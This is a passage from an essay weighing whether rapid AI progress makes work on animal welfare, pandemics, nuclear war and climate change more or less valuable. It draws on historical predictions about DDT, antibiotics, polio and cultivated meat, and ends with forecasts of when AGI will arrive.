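Kankyoku is far more optimistic, putting the chance that AI goes well for animals at 70 per cent, again assuming that it goes well for people. If the chance of it going well for people is also 70 per cent, the chance of it going well for both is 49 per cent on Kankyoku's estimate (0.7 × 0.7) and 21 per cent on Eckerström Liedholm's (0.7 × 0.3). Kankyoku and Eckerström Liedholm both think some people should work specifically on how AI affects animals. Even on Kankyoku's estimate, if general AI safety work makes AI go well for people, there is still a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't go well for animals.

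### Assuming neither

Jim Buhler placed his marker at 0 per cent agreement, though he thinks people have no good reason to believe that AI going well for humans would be good for animals, or to believe the opposite. *Best of*, the Forum's selection of posts from the debate, calls his contribution an example of the sceptic's skill of balancing arguments so evenly that the reader isn't persuaded either way.

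His argument is mainly about whether preventing an AI takeover helps animals. If AI killed everyone or took away their power, animal farming would almost certainly end. Saving humanity therefore means more suffering on farms, at least until people stop farming animals. Animals would benefit overall only if people also improved the lives of wild animals enough to outweigh that suffering. People might do this deliberately, or by building over places where animals live bad lives. Or they might make things worse, with pesticides or by taking wild animals to other planets.

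The answer depends on how many wild animals people would help and by how much, so the number of wild animals alone doesn't settle it. One writer put the chance that human survival would be good for wild animals at 65 per cent. Buhler asked why 65 per cent was more reasonable than 37, which would reverse the conclusion. Nobody can check whether their hunches about such a future are any good, because nobody has seen a world like it.

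Buhler and Eckerström Liedholm disagree partly because they compare a future with aligned AI to different alternatives. If aligned AI ends factory farming in 2045, farmed animals will be better off than they are today, but they will have had ten more years of factory farming than if AI had wiped out humanity in 2035. Buhler concludes only that people who work on AI safety can't assume that animals will benefit too. He doesn't argue for human extinction.

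He is most convincing about wild animals in the distant future, where a small change in the assumptions can turn a good outcome into a terrible one. If people survive and become very rich, it is harder to stay neutral about farmed animals, because raising a whole chicken to eat parts of it would have few economic advantages.

Somebody who accepts Buhler's view can still value a cage-free campaign for the hens it gets out of cages in the next few years. They can't assume that AI will make the campaign unnecessary by looking after the hens, or that the campaign will improve the lives of animals on other planets.

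## Does AI make work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change more or less valuable?

AI can make some problems worse, which may make work on them more valuable, whereas in global health and animal farming the main worry is that AI will leave less for people to do. Pandemics are the clearest case of a problem AI can worsen. If AI supplies the knowledge people lack to make biological weapons, controls on the ingredients become more valuable, and the increase can be large.

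Suppose 1,000 people want to start a deadly outbreak. One in 100 could learn the laboratory work, and anyone who learned it could get the materials, so ten could attack. A check on suppliers that stops 60 per cent of these attackers prevents six attacks. If AI lets one in ten learn the work, 100 people could attack, and the same check prevents 60 attacks. The check is ten times as valuable, even though the world is more dangerous, with 40 possible attackers left instead of four.

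When AI removes one obstacle to a harm, the remaining safeguards generally matter more. This isn't true if AI also defeats those safeguards, for example by helping attackers deceive suppliers. It is also less true if a single attack could cause a global disaster, because stopping 60 out of 100 attackers may not prevent one. That is a reason to spend more on safeguards that still work after an outbreak has begun.

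### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

AI now does better than specialists in written tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, found in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute had already found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments fail.

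AI helps beginners with this kind of work too. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners without it, though the AI did even better alone.

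Laboratory work is harder. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the best AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The people with AI did get further through the individual steps. A later statistical analysis estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

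Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI to test some readers' conclusion that biology depends on hands-on skill that AI can't teach. On one task, only 29 people with AI used a plan that could have worked, partly because the models gave bad advice. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

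Automation could also reduce the skill people need for lab work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. But people built the lab, prepared its chemicals and dealt with breakdowns, and its demonstrations don't show that a beginner could do dangerous work there.

AI companies have become more worried about their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June Anthropic had called the same judgement about an earlier version "much less clear" than for previous models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the September assessment because it may have relied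 on fewer than ten experts and no outside group checked it. However, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model was still highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond earlier ones.

Biological attacks may have been rare for reasons other than a lack of expertise. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that hardly anyone has used biological weapons although the technical barriers seem low, and finds no good explanation for this. If very few violent people want to use disease, AI adds less danger than the tests suggest, although one capable person who did want to would be enough for an attack.

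### Screening, surveillance and masks

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code needs DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares them with dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the government will now test suppliers instead of taking their word for it, and that scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, so NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening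 at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

Much biosecurity work remains to be done. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They also acknowledge that advances in AI and biology could make screening less reliable than they had hoped. Sentinel is therefore starting a second programme on other places where an attacker might need a supplier's help, such as contract laboratories.

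If screening fails, health officials have to notice the outbreak quickly. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that officials often identify a disease only after it has begun to spread, and that testing wastewater, air and genetic samples could shorten the delay. Such monitoring can also detect unexpected diseases.

A good mask filters out an airborne virus whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and an attacker can't easily use AI to design one that gets through. Supplying enough masks is difficult, however. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity* points out that demand for protective equipment can become enormous in a pandemic and that disposable equipment creates a lot of waste, so even small improvements in reusability could help.

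### Could AI-designed medicine make outbreaks easy to stop?

Optimists expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the same abilities that worry the company could help a researcher develop a treatment. If AI could identify a new virus and design a cure within days, screening DNA orders would matter much less.

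But designing a vaccine can already be very quick. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within about two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the time until regulators authorised it that December. Faster design would have saved at most about two days, though AI might also shorten the later stages.

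Delay is also very harmful. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in a month, which multiplies them by about 1,000. Getting a vaccine to everyone in 100 days would be a huge improvement on 2020, but people would still need masks and other ways to slow the disease until the vaccine arrived.

The optimists have a better case if most of the work happens in advance. Scientists could test vaccines against whole families of viruses, or governments could stockpile drugs that work against many of them. AI could make these vaccines and drugs far better than anything available now. People working in biosecurity would still have to run the trials, pay for the stockpiles and keep factories ready. In the long run, AI may well make outbreaks easy to stop, which would make much of this work less valuable. The dangerous period comes before that, if AI has made attacks easier but the defences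 are not yet in place.

### Biosecurity jobs and money

Biosecurity organisations have already turned towards AI. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that their team, with virologists, software engineers, machine-learning researchers and policy specialists, tripled in size during 2025. Much of its work tests whether models would help people cause harm. Investors have also backed new companies. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* lists $30 million for Valthos, $15 million for Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against engineered diseases, and $4 million for the DNA-screening company Aclid.

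These sums are small compared with public budgets. The same article notes that the American government's 2026 budget proposal would cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that funds the development of emergency vaccines and drugs. That is more than seven times what the three companies raised together. The article also casts doubt on whether the companies can make money without government customers. Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* warns that international funding for health security is collapsing just as AI increases the threat. So although AI has brought new money into biosecurity, the ordinary work that the remaining-safeguards rule favours may be losing funding. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asks the United States to pay for both kinds of work, including AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics and medicines as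 well as tests of AI models.

If AI progress stalls, people who specialise in testing new models will have less to do. Disease surveillance, vaccine factories and masks will still be useful, because pandemics will still arise naturally. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness whether the next outbreak is natural or deliberate, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new DNA screening policy. DNA screening would lose some of its value, because fewer people would be able to misuse the DNA than if AI kept improving, but it would still stop some skilled attackers.

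### Nuclear war during the AI transition

Nuclear weapons are different because the knowledge AI provides is unlikely to let many more people build them. Enriching uranium takes large factories, and governments watch for them. The greater danger is that competition over AI makes countries that already have nuclear weapons more likely to use them.

AI might raise the risk of nuclear war by improving surveillance. A country feels safe from a surprise attack if some of its missiles would survive to hit back, usually because they are hidden on submarines or mobile launchers. In a 2018 RAND Corporation paper, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that AI might make these missiles easier to find. Even if AI couldn't find them, a government might fire first in a crisis, or put its weapons on higher alert, because it believed AI could.

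AI could also give governments a reason to attack each other. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a government would probably try to sabotage a rival that was close to dominating the world through AI. It might begin with cyberattacks and then bomb data centres. They thought the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, as the threat of nuclear retaliation has. But a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Nobody has good evidence about how likely this is.

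A rough calculation shows how a higher risk of nuclear war in the near term could offset the effect of AI solving the problem later. Assume the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year and a programme cuts it by a tenth. Over 40 years, the programme lowers the total risk by about 2 percentage points. If AI ends the nuclear danger after ten years, the reduction is only 0.5 points. If rivalry over AI also doubles the yearly risk during those ten years, the reduction is 1 point. The programme then loses half its value instead of three-quarters, and the yearly risk would have to quadruple for the programme to keep its full value.

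People with experience of arms control may also be useful in AI negotiations. After the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years to check what left it. Inspectors could also count advanced AI chips, because they are physical objects that come from very few factories. But an AI model is much easier to copy than a warhead, and an inspector can't easily tell what a data centre is computing. Private companies also build the most advanced AI, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Experience of crisis hotlines and of negotiating with distrustful officials should carry over more easily than the rules for counting weapons. Some organisations already work on both subjects, such as NTI, which began with nuclear weapons and now has programmes on biology and AI.

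### Will AI solve climate change?

Schmidt has made the best-known argument for relying on AI to deal with climate change. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, he said that the world wouldn't meet its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. In April 2025 he told a committee of Congress that the AI industry quickly needed more energy of every kind, renewable or not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. Altman did not say that countries should give up their climate targets, but Schmidt's argument makes it easier for countries to do that.

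Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency. The agency expected their use to more than double by 2030, to just under 3 per cent of the total. Their effect on electricity demand is much larger in places with many data centres, and in the United States they account for nearly half of the expected growth. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen by 48 per cent in four years, partly because of data centres.

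The agency also estimated that existing uses of AI, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, several times what data centres would emit. That would require companies to adopt these uses widely, and the agency saw no sign that they were on course to do so. Schmidt's choice between AI and climate targets is partly a false one, because most emissions come from cars, power stations, steelworks, farms and buildings that have nothing to do with AI. A government can let companies build data centres and still keep its targets for everything else.

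AI could help more by inventing something new, such as much better batteries or a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But the world already has cheap solar panels and often can't connect them to the grid. The International Energy Agency found in 2023 that a solar or wind farm usually takes one to five years to build, while the power lines it needs can take five to fifteen. About 1,500 gigawatts of projects at an advanced stage were waiting for a connection. If AI keeps making clean technology cheaper, delays in permits and power lines will hold back more of it, and people who can shorten those delays will achieve more. Robots might eventually build the lines faster, but disputes with landowners would remain.

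Waiting for AI would also allow more warming. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C. Ten more years at the present rate would add about 0.18°C, which would last for centuries unless somebody removed the gas. Removing the 400 billion tonnes emitted in those ten years would cost $40 trillion at $100 a tonne, about a third of the world's annual output. An economy transformed by AI might be able to afford that, but it couldn't bring back species that had died out in the meantime.

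Much of the harm from today's emissions will come after 2050, while many AI forecasts concern the next ten or twenty years. The value of cutting emissions therefore depends more on AI than the value of handing out bed nets does. Someone who is confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 and that people will use it to clean up the atmosphere has good reason to expect less from a project that will start cutting emissions in 2045. The value of heat warnings and flood defences depends much less on AI, because they protect people from warming that has already happened.

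## How did earlier predictions of this kind turn out?

In the 1950s and 1960s, people expected atomic power, insecticides and antibiotics to end problems such as hunger and infectious disease, as people now expect AI to do. Others thought famine or nuclear war was inevitable. Enough time has passed to compare these predictions with what happened, and in some cases to see what people lost by acting on them.

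### Atomic power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected great famines to end and people to live far longer. Supporters of nuclear power later said he was thinking of fusion, which was then a secret programme. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, nothing in Strauss's papers supports this. When reporters asked him a few days later about power from ordinary reactors, he said the day might be close at hand and he hoped to live to see it.

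Electricity companies didn't believe him. The president of a Cleveland company called the idea a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have had to pay for power stations, lines and staff. Nuclear reactors now produce about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and companies still meter the electricity households use.

The forecast about famine failed even sooner. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961, largely because officials took grain from villages on the basis of exaggerated harvest reports, a problem that cheap electricity wouldn't have solved.

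The Cleveland executive's objection also applies to AI, because almost free research saves much money or time only where research accounted for most of the cost or delay.

### DDT and malaria

People had better reasons to be optimistic about the insecticide DDT. Spraying it on the inside walls of a house once or twice a year was enough to keep killing the mosquitoes that rested there. Trials in the 1940s and early 1950s stopped malaria from spreading in several places, and in 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign to eradicate the disease. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) quotes a UNICEF official who expected a campaign to need four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation.

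The planners thought they already knew all they needed to, so they considered further research unnecessary. National programmes stopped draining marshes and protecting people from bites. The campaign passed over experienced malaria scientists, who wanted to adapt the plan to local conditions, and chose new staff whom WHO trained to follow it. Research funding shrank around the world, and there was little reason to train more specialists in a disease that seemed about to disappear. One malaria scientist later wrote that it took ten years and a war to halt the decline. The war was Vietnam, which led the US army to start looking for new malaria drugs.

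The campaign still had considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands or relatively rich places, according to *The Global Health System*. *The architecture and effect of participation* reports that the countries that eliminated malaria were mainly those that already had strong programmes. *A sticky situation* found that malaria had come back in only 4 of the 50 countries that had eliminated it, so a malaria specialist in Italy, for example, could safely move on to other work.

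Countries that came close to eliminating malaria but didn't finish fared much worse. Sri Lanka had 17 cases in 1963, only six of them caught inside the country. The authorities then disbanded many of the spraying teams. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* describes the epidemic that followed in 1967 and 1968, with more than 500,000 cases. Several more epidemics came later, including one of 680,000 cases in 1987, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*.

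In India, DDT supplied by the United States helped cut malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. After American support ended, India had over 30 per cent less insecticide than it needed, and cases rose to 6 million by 1976. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found 75 malaria resurgences in 61 countries. Published accounts attributed 68 of them at least partly to weaker control programmes, and only 24 to resistance to drugs or insecticides. Most of these explanations were asserted without detailed analysis, but 27 of the 45 that included it also cited weaker programmes.

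Some donors left because the work was succeeding. In Thailand, the share of blood tests positive for malaria had fallen to 1.7 per cent in 1969. Foreign donors phased out their help in 1970, and within six years the share had risen to 8 per cent.

Even at the 1976 peak, India had far fewer malaria cases than before DDT, so the optimists were right that the insecticide was powerful. But they were wrong to abandon so many other methods, including preventing bites, which became the most effective method once people began treating bed nets with insecticide. In 2015 Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and that nets accounted for 68 per cent of them.

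### Antibiotics and AIDS

Many doctors in rich countries thought that antibiotics and vaccines had more or less dealt with infectious disease. *Emerging infectious diseases* quotes a forecast from the 1970s that the future of infectious disease would be "very dull", barring major catastrophes. In 1978 Robert Petersdorf, an eminent infectious-disease physician, couldn't imagine a need for the 309 specialists then finishing their training "unless they spend their time culturing each other", meaning growing one another's germs in the laboratory. Spellberg (2020), in *Alignment With Market Forces*, treats this as a prediction that the specialty would end.

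Doctors recognised the first cases of AIDS three years later. HIV has since infected more than 84 million people and killed 40 million of them, according to Precision Vaccinations' *It Ain’t Over Till It’s Over…but It’s Never Over*, which excerpts an essay by Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious-disease scientist for decades.

In *ASHE careers*, Weber (2025) remembers telling the head of epidemiology at Harvard's public health school about a plan to study infectious diseases. The professor called it a bad idea and said people should only read about such diseases in history books. Weber ignored the advice and has worked in the field for more than 40 years. In 1982, with AIDS already spreading, the US Centers for Disease Control considered laying off between 350 and 780 of its 3,700 employees, about half of them in infectious disease. *Giants on Clay Feet* attributes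 this to the Reagan government's budget cuts, so optimism about antibiotics was at most part of the reason.

The best-known example of this optimism is a false story that US Surgeon General William Stewart said in the 1960s that it was time to "close the book" on infectious diseases. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, journals and congressional records and found no source for the remark. One popular book cites a 1967 speech, but in that speech Stewart said that warning flags were still flying. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake also found that other prominent people, including a Nobel laureate, did believe medicine had beaten infectious disease.

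Spellberg and Taylor-Blake also defend Stewart for moving attention towards chronic illness. Cancer and heart disease had become the main causes of death in the United States, so it made sense to spend more on them. Work on infections mattered less there than work on chronic illness, but it was still useful, and somebody had to be ready for a new disease.

Petersdorf's doubt was also partly about jobs. In 1986 he complained that infectious-disease doctors struggled to make a living, and in 2019 more than a third of American training programmes in the specialty still had unfilled places. Spellberg blames low pay, which is unrelated to the predictions. The field recovered faster than malaria research. AIDS sharply increased young doctors' interest in it, according to NIH's *Dr. Fauci reflects on the perpetual challenge of infectious diseases* (2022), probably because the patients were in American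 hospitals.

### Meat without the animal

Winston Churchill predicted cultivated meat in his 1931 essay *Fifty Years Hence*, writing that people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" by growing the breast or wing separately. If we take the title as the deadline, this should have happened by 1981. Scientists served the first cultivated burger in 2013, and a restaurant in Singapore sold the first cultivated chicken in 2020.

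Churchill was good at forecasting inventions, and in the same essay he predicted nuclear energy and wireless telephones. He was worse at predicting what people would do with them. He wrote that the struggle to produce food was a war already won, at least for what he called the civilized races. Millions starved in the Soviet Union over the next two years. In 1943 a famine killed about three million people in British-ruled Bengal, where Churchill, as prime minister, could have sent more grain.

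Nobody seems to have stopped campaigning for animals because of Churchill, so his forecast is evidence only about timing. In 2021, Neil Dullaghan, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, compiled 273 public predictions about cultivated meat. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, 75 were wrong. Most of the predictions came from cultivated meat companies, which had investors to impress, so independent forecasters might have done better. But advocates mostly heard the companies' dates. Someone who gave up cage-free campaigns in 2015 because they expected supermarkets to soon be full of cultivated chicken would have made a serious mistake.

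### Famine and nuclear war

In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They expected more famine than American grain could relieve. They therefore wanted the United States to triage hungry countries and send nothing to those that would starve anyway. They put India and Egypt in this group.

The American government never adopted the plan, although President Lyndon Johnson was already releasing grain to India a little at a time to press its government to reform agriculture. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for high-yielding wheat, which Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had bred in Mexico. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, an early success of the Green Revolution. The famine that the Paddocks predicted didn't happen, and India's population has nearly tripled since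 then. But hunger hasn't disappeared. In a survey from 2019 to 2021, about 35 per cent of Indian children under five were too short for their age, a common sign of poor nutrition.

The new wheat needed fertiliser and irrigation, and the government encouraged farmers to plant it by guaranteeing a price for the grain. American food aid kept people alive through the droughts of 1965 to 1967. If the United States had stopped sending food to India in 1965, many people would have died just before the harvests that could have fed them.

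In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, barbarism or world government. He spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, while other people carried on with work that a nuclear war would have wiped out. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox, which was killing around two million people a year. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, and the last natural case was in 1977.

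Our survival doesn't show that Russell was foolish to worry. If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right, so anyone looking back at predictions of extinction will find that they all failed. The smallpox campaign was worth running even if the danger was very high because, like the law to spare hens, it would have lost its later benefits only if the catastrophe had happened, and it saved many lives in the meantime.

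### Horses and polio

Technology sometimes ends a problem that campaigners have worked on for decades. In the nineteenth century, the treatment of working horses was one of the main concerns of animal welfare societies. In 1899 *Scientific American* predicted that the motor car would make city streets clean and quiet. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Cars, lorries and tractors had taken over most of their work, so the change did not depend on persuading carters to care more about horses.

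Machines took much longer to replace horses than people might have guessed from the first steam engines. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created many short ones, because horses had to carry goods to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States roughly tripled between 1870 and 1915. A campaigner who in 1870 gave up on laws against beating horses, expecting steam to make such laws unnecessary, would have abandoned tens of millions of animals.

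Polio is an even closer match for what people now expect of AI. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, paid for patients' care, including the iron lungs that helped some of them breathe. A vaccine became available in 1955, and polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962. People who had planned long careers running iron lungs would have needed to find other work. In 1958 the charity, now called the March of Dimes, switched its focus from polio to birth defects.

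But the same charity had funded Jonas Salk's development of the vaccine and the trial that tested it on more than a million children. If its donors had kept their money and waited for scientists to solve polio, the vaccine would probably have come later.

### Did kerosene save the whales?

In a popular story, kerosene saved the whales by replacing whale oil in lamps. In 1861, two years after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania, *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of whales in evening dress holding a ball to celebrate the discovery. Kerosene did take over the market for lamp oil, and the American whaling fleet shrank.

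But whalers went on to kill more whales than before. Steamships and exploding harpoons let them catch faster species that had usually escaped, and manufacturers learned to turn whale oil into margarine. Robert Rocha and colleagues added up the catches and found that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. About 760,000 of these were sperm whales, compared with roughly 300,000 in the previous two centuries.

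Commercial whaling largely stopped after governments voted for a moratorium in 1982. By then, few whales were left to catch in many places, and campaigners had spent years demanding a ban. Technology also helped by making whale products easy to replace with vegetable oils and synthetic lubricants, so the ban cost most countries very little.

For farmed animals, this suggests that even cheap cultivated meat may not be enough if AI also finds new uses for live animals.

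### Why some of these predictions came true

Cars spread because they made the people who bought them better off, and the new wheat spread among many Indian farmers for the same reason. Malaria spraying mostly protected people who couldn't afford it, so it lasted only as long as governments or donors paid for it. The polio vaccine also depended on charity and public money, but a child who had received a full course didn't need more doses every year. Similarly, malaria rarely came back in countries that had eliminated it.

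A technology therefore seems most likely to make other work unnecessary if its users gain enough to pay for it themselves, or if people need to make the effort only once. A single-dose malaria vaccine with lifelong protection would be fairly close to the polio vaccine. AI advice for rural clinics is more like spraying, because somebody has to pay every year for the staff and medicines that make the advice useful. Cultivated meat could spread as cars did, but only if shoppers or meat companies prefer it for their own reasons.

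The technology must also deal with the whole problem. Kerosene replaced only one use of whales, and nuclear reactors reduced only the fuel cost in an electricity bill.

In all the successes, people still had to deliver the technology, and it helped if they had started work before the breakthrough. Most of the countries that eliminated malaria had good programmes before DDT arrived. India had agricultural scientists who could test Mexican wheat in Indian conditions. Some work on a problem may therefore become more valuable when a breakthrough comes, because it helps the breakthrough reach people sooner.

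### How much can so few cases show?

These cases are a small and biased sample. People enjoy repeating confident predictions that failed, so those are easier to find than dull ones that came true. Writers even repeated the Stewart quotation for decades, although he never said it. Dullaghan's collection avoids some of this bias because it includes predictions that nobody remembers, but it covers only one industry. The share of predictions that failed here is therefore not a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will solve a given problem.

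The cases are most useful as evidence of how predictions fail. Malaria has the most informative record, because researchers have studied dozens of places where it returned. It usually came back because people stopped doing control work, and less often because the technology failed.

The most serious objection is that none of these technologies could do the delivery work itself. People still had to train the teams that sprayed DDT and negotiate with finance ministers over wheat. If AI becomes able to do nearly everything people can, as the supporter who expects it to replace campaigners believes, it might supply the staff and planning that earlier inventions lacked.

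Some of the malaria failures look like ones such an AI could have prevented. Sri Lanka's monitoring system did not respond to four years of rising cases, and software tracking the same figures probably would have. In the western highlands of Kenya, spraying cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so the local government stopped. Robots that sprayed houses for almost nothing would have removed that problem.

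Cohen and colleagues found that shortages of money contributed to 37 of the 75 resurgences, and complacency or poor management to 32. Cheap and capable AI might have helped with many of these. War or disaster disrupted 17 programmes, and governments or donors deliberately stopped 17. AI could make these events less damaging, but people could still start wars or close a programme because they thought its work was done. A resurgence can have several causes, so adding these numbers wouldn't give the share that AI would have prevented.

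The historical record is therefore strong evidence that an invention alone won't end a problem, but much weaker evidence about AI that could also build and deliver what it invents. Until that kind of AI exists, people have to deliver the inventions, and if they stop too soon, it can take a long time to recover. Sri Lanka had cut locally caught malaria to six cases in 1963, but didn't record its last one until 2012.

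## In which AI futures do careers outside AI still matter?

People who follow AI closely disagree about whether it will soon deliver its own inventions or never get that far. The table describes seven possible futures and the work that would remain in each on causes such as health, animals and pandemics. One future can follow another. For example, governments might hold AI back for ten years and then let it make everyone rich. Each row covers only the work that remains once that future has begun, so anything people achieve before then is additional.

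| Future | Health and poverty | Animals | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Nearly all present work | Nearly all present work | Natural outbreaks, and attackers who use today's AI |
| AI is powerful but spreads slowly | Paying for better medicines and delivering them | Campaigns, laws and permission to sell meat substitutes | More than now, because attackers may get help before defences are ready |
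| Governments or companies hold AI back | Present work, while the limits last | Present work, and preventing bad lock-in | Building defences before stronger models arrive |
| Abundance, widely shared | Little, except where rulers refuse help | Persuading people to care, above all about wild animals | Little, once good defences are everywhere |
| Abundance, held by a few | Persuading the owners to give, and delivering what they give | Persuading a few very powerful people | Protecting countries that can't pay |
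| People gradually lose influence | Present work, with less and less official support | Present work, if farms carry on | Present work, with less and less official support |
| Extinction | None | None | None, though good defences might stop an AI from killing everyone with a disease |

### How soon do forecasters expect it?

The earliest dates are for AI that can do AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. It reported in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it was using AI to do the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts forward mainly because of this report. They now think that, provided nobody deliberately slows down, 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers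 working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but AI's results in mathematics changed his mind. AI solved famous problems by trying ideas persistently and combining methods from different fields. Patel thinks this approach will work even better in AI research, because companies mainly want recipes that make their models measurably better and don't care much why they work.

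Later that month Patel hosted a debate between two researchers, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts, put that chance above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for this is strong enough yet.

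Forecasting platforms and panels give later dates than Lifland and colleagues. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median date for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 2030 before METR published its report. The middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To count, a single system has to pass a conversation test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge and coding. In early 2025 the median was April 2030, so it moved seven months later during a period of very rapid progress. The robot requirement may be part of the reason, because AI can get better at tasks like proving theorems without getting better at controlling robots.

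In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a stricter kind of AGI, one that does better than about 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

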